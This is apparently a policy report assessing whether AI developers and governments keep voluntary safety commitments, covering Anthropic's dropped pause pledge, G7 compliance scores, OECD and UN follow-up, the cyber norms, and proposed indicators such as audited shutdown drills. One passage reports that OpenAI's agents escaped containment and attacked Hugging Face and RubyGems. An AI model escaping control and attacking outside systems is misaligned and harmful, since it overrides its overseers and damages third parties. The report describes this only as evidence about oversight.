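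Anthropic has a good case that its policy allowed this amendment. It calls the policy a "living document" and had already revised it several times. The previous version required the board of directors to approve changes, and Anthropic explained this one publicly. Stelling's team contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. Still, people can rely less on any particular sentence in a policy that is easy to amend, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of Anthropic's policy since February, the latest of them 3.4.

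The Seoul promise is harder to amend because one signatory cannot rewrite it alone. Anthropic made it alongside other companies, at the invitation of the British and South Korean governments, and it included a commitment not to develop a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But the companies kept the right to set their own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that only the protections on its own list count, and that its recommendations for the industry do not. Under that reading it would still be complying, but each company could decide for itself what the most important part of the promise meant. Anthropic would clearly breach the promise only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it had itself judged to be above a threshold.

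Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is strong evidence that the norm of pausing unilaterally was weak. The company kept its policy while compliance was affordable, and says it put the third level of safeguards in place at reasonable cost. It dropped the commitment when the next levels looked likely to cost much more. Competition alone cannot explain the change, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The difference was that governments now seemed less likely to make everyone else stop too.

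Google DeepMind's current framework similarly allows it to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If every company measures itself against the others, all of them can become less careful without any one looking reckless. Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place in the Index, although the reviewers told it to restore the commitment.

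Anthropic's argument about competitors is coherent, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. It is a better argument for a common rule than for having no rule. Dario Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down is consistent with the argument, since he was asking other companies to slow down too.

A legal duty could make such changes harder, but only if it applied to the document being changed. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can also fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for such legal requirements, so removing the pause from its better-known policy may not have changed anything California could enforce.

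### Whether the promises changed anything

Even a perfect compliance score would not show that a commitment had changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. They did not score companies that never signed or measure what the signatories did before signing, so they cannot separate the effect of signing from existing differences between companies that sign and those that don't.

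Companies seem more likely to keep commitments that serve their commercial interests. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them attract customers. Eight of the 16 scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, a practice that tends to produce bad news.

The best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed something comes from Anthropic. The company says that its safety policy pushed staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic has an interest in making these claims, but the filters exist and the other two companies did adopt their policies afterward. Governments were also pressing developers for safety policies at the time, notably around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, so Anthropic's example is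 not the only possible cause of the other companies' policies.

None of these studies could observe what happened inside the laboratories. The Future of Life Institute's researchers had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and could not assess how well companies protected their model weights. OpenAI came first in the White House study and led on risk assessment in the Index published in July 2026. That same month, its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The grade was not necessarily wrong, because a company can test widely but contain its tests badly, but it would have misled anyone who read it as a forecast. Readers also could not have known that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May, since independent researchers revealed this only in September.

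Later studies will also have trouble telling why companies keep their promises, because the Commission can now enforce the AI Act. If Mistral publishes a framework, it may be keeping its Seoul promise or trying to avoid a fine. Researchers could learn more from promises that go beyond the law. For example, the Code does not require a shutdown switch, so if the Paris signatories build the mechanisms they promised, the AI Act is less likely to be the reason.

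Checking whether companies have kept their commitments would require access to the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors under its voluntary accord. An auditor could test the shutdown mechanism and examine practices that a company like Alder keeps private. The public will learn the results only if the companies or the government release them.

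## Whether governments have kept non-binding commitments

Governments made political promises to one another long before AI companies wrote safety policies, so researchers have a longer record of whether governments keep theirs. The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has graded how well G7 members keep their summit promises every year since 1996. Its scores for AI are high, but most of those promises were easy to keep.

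### How the G7 scores work

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) gives a member +1 for full or nearly full compliance with a promise and −1 for complete or nearly complete failure. A member gets 0 if its work is still in progress or if something outside the executive branch, such as a parliament, prevented it from acting.

The researchers count the EU as a member of the G7, which makes eight members. Suppose five get +1, two get 0 and one gets −1. The scores add up to 4, so the average is 0.5. To turn this into a percentage, the researchers add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, which gives 75%.

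A score of 75% does not mean that governments did three-quarters of what they promised. Four members at +1 and four at 0 would also produce 75%, even though none had failed. If all eight had started work and none had finished, the score would be 50%.

The analysts rely on public evidence and give a member −1 if they search thoroughly and find nothing either way. A low score can therefore reflect secrecy rather than inaction, as in the studies of companies.

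### AI promises since the Hiroshima summit

The researchers check only a sample of promises. Hazra and Bisagni (2024), in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, graded 20 of the 653 promises that leaders made in Hiroshima, and none of those 20 was about AI. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025), the group's director, reports the score for that summit's AI promise, which comes from a separate assessment. The later scores are from Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*.

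| Summit | AI promise | Score | Members with a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% | None |
| Apulia, 2024 | Ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% | France |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI for secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |

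No member scored −1 on any of the four AI promises. Canada, Germany, Italy and the EU got full marks on all four, and Japan came last with an average of 75%. Across all 20 promises from Kananaskis, Japan was also last, with 65%, and the EU was first, with 95%. The ranking on AI means little because, with only four promises, changing one grade by one step moves a member's average by 12.5 percentage points.

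Kirton calculates average compliance of 92% for the four AI promises assessed between 2018 and 2023, compared with 78% for G7 promises on all subjects since the summits began. He concludes that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise together. That conclusion is too strong for AI safety, because none of the promises in the table asked a government to test a frontier model, report an incident or restrain a developer. By Kirton's count, only eight of the 47 promises in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI recognised any risks. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, also found that the summit's discussions mostly left out the governance of leading AI models.

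A more useful lesson from the scores is that compliance can fall after a change of government. In December 2024, the United States had an interim score of 95% on the promises made in Apulia. By May 2025, four months into Donald Trump's second term, its score had fallen to 75%, while no other member's score fell. The promises were the same, but Trump didn't share his predecessor's views on subjects such as climate finance.

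### Why vague promises are easy to keep

To grade members on the 2024 promise on AI and work, Rudolph and MacKellar had to define what "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities" meant in practice. They gave a member +1 for at least four strong actions, such as funding research on how AI will change work or setting up retraining schemes. A member got 0 for one to three strong actions, or for several weak ones such as attending meetings. It got −1 if it did less, acted against the promise, or promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusiveness.

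A large, rich country will usually have four such programmes whether or not its leader has attended a summit. If the analysts had required ten, the average might have been much lower. When a promise is vague, the people who grade compliance decide afterwards how much a government must do to keep it.

Even vague commitments can score poorly. At Kananaskis, leaders made a very vague promise to "foster a common understanding" of transnational repression, which is when governments threaten or attack their critics abroad. France, Germany and Italy still scored −1, and the average was only 56%.

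Governments sometimes keep precise promises too. In 2024 the G7 promised to make about $50 billion available to Ukraine by the end of the year, and every member got full marks. The lowest score of 2025, 31%, was for a roadmap, with no deadline, towards a market in critical minerals with agreed standards. Governments had a strong shared reason to pay Ukraine, and the deadline made delay visible.

Members can also keep a promise by carrying on as before. The manual counts promises to continue past behaviour, and it does not require "strict causality" between a promise and the action that fulfils it. In an older scoring guide, in *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000), the first criterion for ambition was whether a promise changes or maintains the status quo. The 2025 promise to "sustain" investment in AI programmes maintains the status quo.

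Governments' own accounts have the same problem. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), includes in Japan's entry the AI law that Japan enacted in May 2025, the month before the leaders launched the roadmap.

### How the OECD and the UN follow up

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and more than 40 governments now adhere to them. A 2024 update added a norm on human control, under which people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD's members told one of its committees to report on implementation within five years and regularly after that.

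The OECD relies heavily for this monitoring on a database of policies that governments submit themselves. By 2023, it held more than 900 initiatives from about 70 jurisdictions. This is good evidence that governments are working on AI policy but weaker evidence that they follow the Principles, because a subsidy for AI start-ups and a rule on shutting down dangerous systems each count as one initiative.

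The OECD's influence is easier to trace in legal texts, where the wording can be compared. EU lawmakers based the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's voluntary one. Companies must now apply the Act's definition to find out whether the Act covers their products.

The UN's members will review the Global Digital Compact at a coming high-level meeting, using a progress report from the Secretary-General. On AI, they will be able to report that they have set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Their promises on transparency and human oversight will be much harder to assess because the Compact has no indicators for them.

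### The closest test: eleven norms for cyberspace

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly then adopted a resolution, without a vote, calling on all members to be guided by them. Like the texts on frontier AI, these norms cover a technology that has civilian and military uses, and it is often hard to prove who did what with it. But the norms started with an advantage over the Call and the Paris Declaration because the most powerful states accepted them.

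Under eight of the norms, states should do something, such as protect their own critical infrastructure or help a country under attack. Under the other three, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, harm those countries' emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their own territory for wrongful acts online.

Since 2021, governments have been able to use a voluntary survey, hosted by the UN's disarmament research institute, to describe how they apply the norms. In 2024 a UN working group added a checklist of practical steps. Governments that publish their answers mostly describe laws, agencies and strategies. Few outsiders could check what they leave out about their intelligence services.

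Governments have made progress on the norms that involve taking action. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted 139 countries with an active national team for responding to cyber incidents in 2024, up from 109 in its 2021 index. The number with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from 107 to 132. Ransomware also gave governments reason to take these steps, so the norms can explain only part of the progress.

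The record on restraint is much worse. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion, an attack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

No court or inspectorate decides whether a state has broken one of the norms, so victims and their allies have responded themselves by naming the state they hold responsible and sometimes imposing sanctions. The EU first used its cyber sanctions in 2020, against six people and three organisations. When it blamed Russia for the satellite attack, it argued that Russia had acted against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. In 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over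 an attack on Albanian government networks. The White House backed Albania and cited the norm on critical infrastructure.

These responses did not stop the attacks. They may have deterred some, but nobody can know how many. The accused governments usually deny involvement instead of arguing that such attacks are acceptable, which suggests that even states that appear to break the norm give it some weight.

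Governments will probably keep promises on frontier AI to build something useful to themselves, such as a testing institute or a contact point for incidents. They are less likely to keep promises to limit themselves when they think doing so would give a rival the advantage.

### When states comply

Dinah Shelton's *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), the standard starting point for research on this question, collects case studies on non-binding norms in areas such as the environment, trade, human rights and arms control. It found that states often comply with such norms, and that legal form is only one of several influences on compliance, along with monitoring, clear content, domestic support and links to binding law.

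Its case on drift nets is especially relevant because the norm came from the General Assembly. Fishing fleets were using nets many kilometres long, which also killed dolphins and seabirds. In December 1991, the Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large drift nets on the high seas by the end of 1992. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the main fleets, largely stopped using them, although some Italian boats continued in the Mediterranean.

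The resolution set a deadline and covered conduct that could be observed from ships and aircraft. The United States also backed it by threatening to ban fish imports from countries that kept using the nets. The EU could similarly back a voluntary norm on frontier AI, since it can already keep non-compliant models off its market under the AI Act. But compliance would be harder to verify, because inspectors cannot observe the purpose of a training run as they can a net from the air.

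Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006) compared voluntary and binding rules more directly in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, using the cases of North Sea pollution, cross-border air pollution, and fishing subsidies. They found that states agreed on ambitious goals more easily in non-binding forums, largely because these were more flexible about who took part and which sectors they covered. Ambitious pledges could also put pressure on reluctant governments in later talks on binding rules.

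Binding rules were usually implemented better, partly because negotiators prepared them more thoroughly and partly because they came with stricter checks. States can create strict checks for non-binding agreements too, according to the same research. The Paris Declaration is non-binding, which allows more ambition, but in several places it is less ambitious than the EU's binding rules, so it does not fit the pattern well. Its signatories gave up the main advantage of a binding text and gained little ambition in return.

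### Telling influence from existing plans

High compliance can be a sign of low ambition. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. The argument is at least as strong for political declarations, which are easier to sign.

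One way to estimate what a promise changed is to compare signatories with similar countries that did not sign. Suppose five of the nine Paris governments required outside testing of frontier models when they signed, and eight did a year later. Eight scores of +1 and one of −1 would give a high overall score of 89%. But if the number rose from three to five among nine similar governments that never signed, two of the signatories' three new rules would probably have come anyway. The best estimate would then be that the declaration changed one government's policy.

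Even that could be too generous, because governments that sign, like companies that sign, may have been keener to begin with.

Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It is also preparing a national strategy on AI safety. Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) reported on the strategy on 12 October, four weeks before Norway signed the Paris Declaration, so the strategy did not begin as follow-up to it. The Call came three weeks before Urke's article and might have influenced the strategy. But Norway launched the Call itself, so the same worries probably led the government to both the Call and the strategy.

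Officials' papers would be the best evidence of whether a declaration changed what a government did. If a ministry's budget request cites the Paris Declaration and includes money that earlier drafts did not, the declaration probably influenced the request.

### Scoring the Call and the Paris Declaration

The Toronto manual would exclude much of the Call, because phrases such as "call on" do not normally count as commitments. This is sensible for the demands on companies, which had promised nothing. But the leaders also addressed governments, including their own, so it is fair to ask whether their own governments did what they called for.

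The promises in the table could be scored a year after each text appeared, in September 2027 for the Call and November 2027 for the Paris Declaration. Neither text contains indicators, so the ones given here are suggestions.

| Promise | Who gets a score | Indicator for +1 | What would earn a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris: confidential channels for whistleblowers | Each government | A working channel for concerns about systemic AI risks, with protection against retaliation | A draft law or an announcement |
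| Paris: publish non-sensitive evaluation findings | Each signatory that evaluates models | Findings published in the agreed standard format | Findings published in another format |
| Paris: public repository of evaluation material | All signatories together | A public site with material from several of them | A site with no material |
| Paris: common evaluation framework | All signatories together | A published framework | A published draft |
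| Paris: disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Each frontier developer | A public report for every new frontier model | Reports for only some models |
| Paris: shutdown mechanisms | Each frontier developer | A successful drill in front of an outside auditor, covering training and internal use | A description without a test |
| Call: shared reporting of serious incidents | Each government and the Commission | A written arrangement with another signatory and a named contact point | Talks under way |
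| Call: explore an international institution | Each government | Sponsoring a formal proposal at the UN | A speech in favour |

The whistleblower promise is the easiest to score, but Finland, France and the Netherlands could get full marks for reporting channels that EU law already required. Britain also has a general law that protects whistleblowers. A fair grader would record which channels and protections existed on 9 November 2026 and credit anything new separately.

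The manual's rule on missing evidence would be a problem for incident sharing, because governments have good reasons to keep the reports secret. They could solve this by publishing how many reports they exchanged each year and how quickly, without the contents. For the repository and the framework, a joint score would not show whether a signatory had left all the work to the others, so graders should also list who contributed.

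Several other promises are too vague to score:

- **Human control.** The Call's signatories made nobody responsible for it, so there is nobody to score.
- **Independent evaluation.** Graders could count outside evaluations, but a company with none could reply that none was "appropriate".
- **Legal responsibility for large-scale damage.** A minister could "recognize the need" for clear laws with one sentence in a speech.
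- **A cooperation mechanism for incidents.** A single meeting that explored the idea and decided against it would count as success.

The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards falls in between, because graders would have to leave it blank for countries without such standards.

The Paris signatories also left out features that might have helped them keep their commitments. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* uses the term "catalysts" for features that analysts and practitioners think raise compliance. The manual's list of catalysts includes promises to monitor one's own progress and to review it at a later meeting, neither of which the Paris Declaration contains.

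Nobody is responsible for assessing whether governments comply with these texts. The Toronto researchers cover the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and only four of the nine Paris governments belong to the G7. A university or civil-society group could do the work cheaply, since most of the indicators require only public documents. It should publish its thresholds before the evidence comes in, so that it cannot adjust them to fit what governments did.
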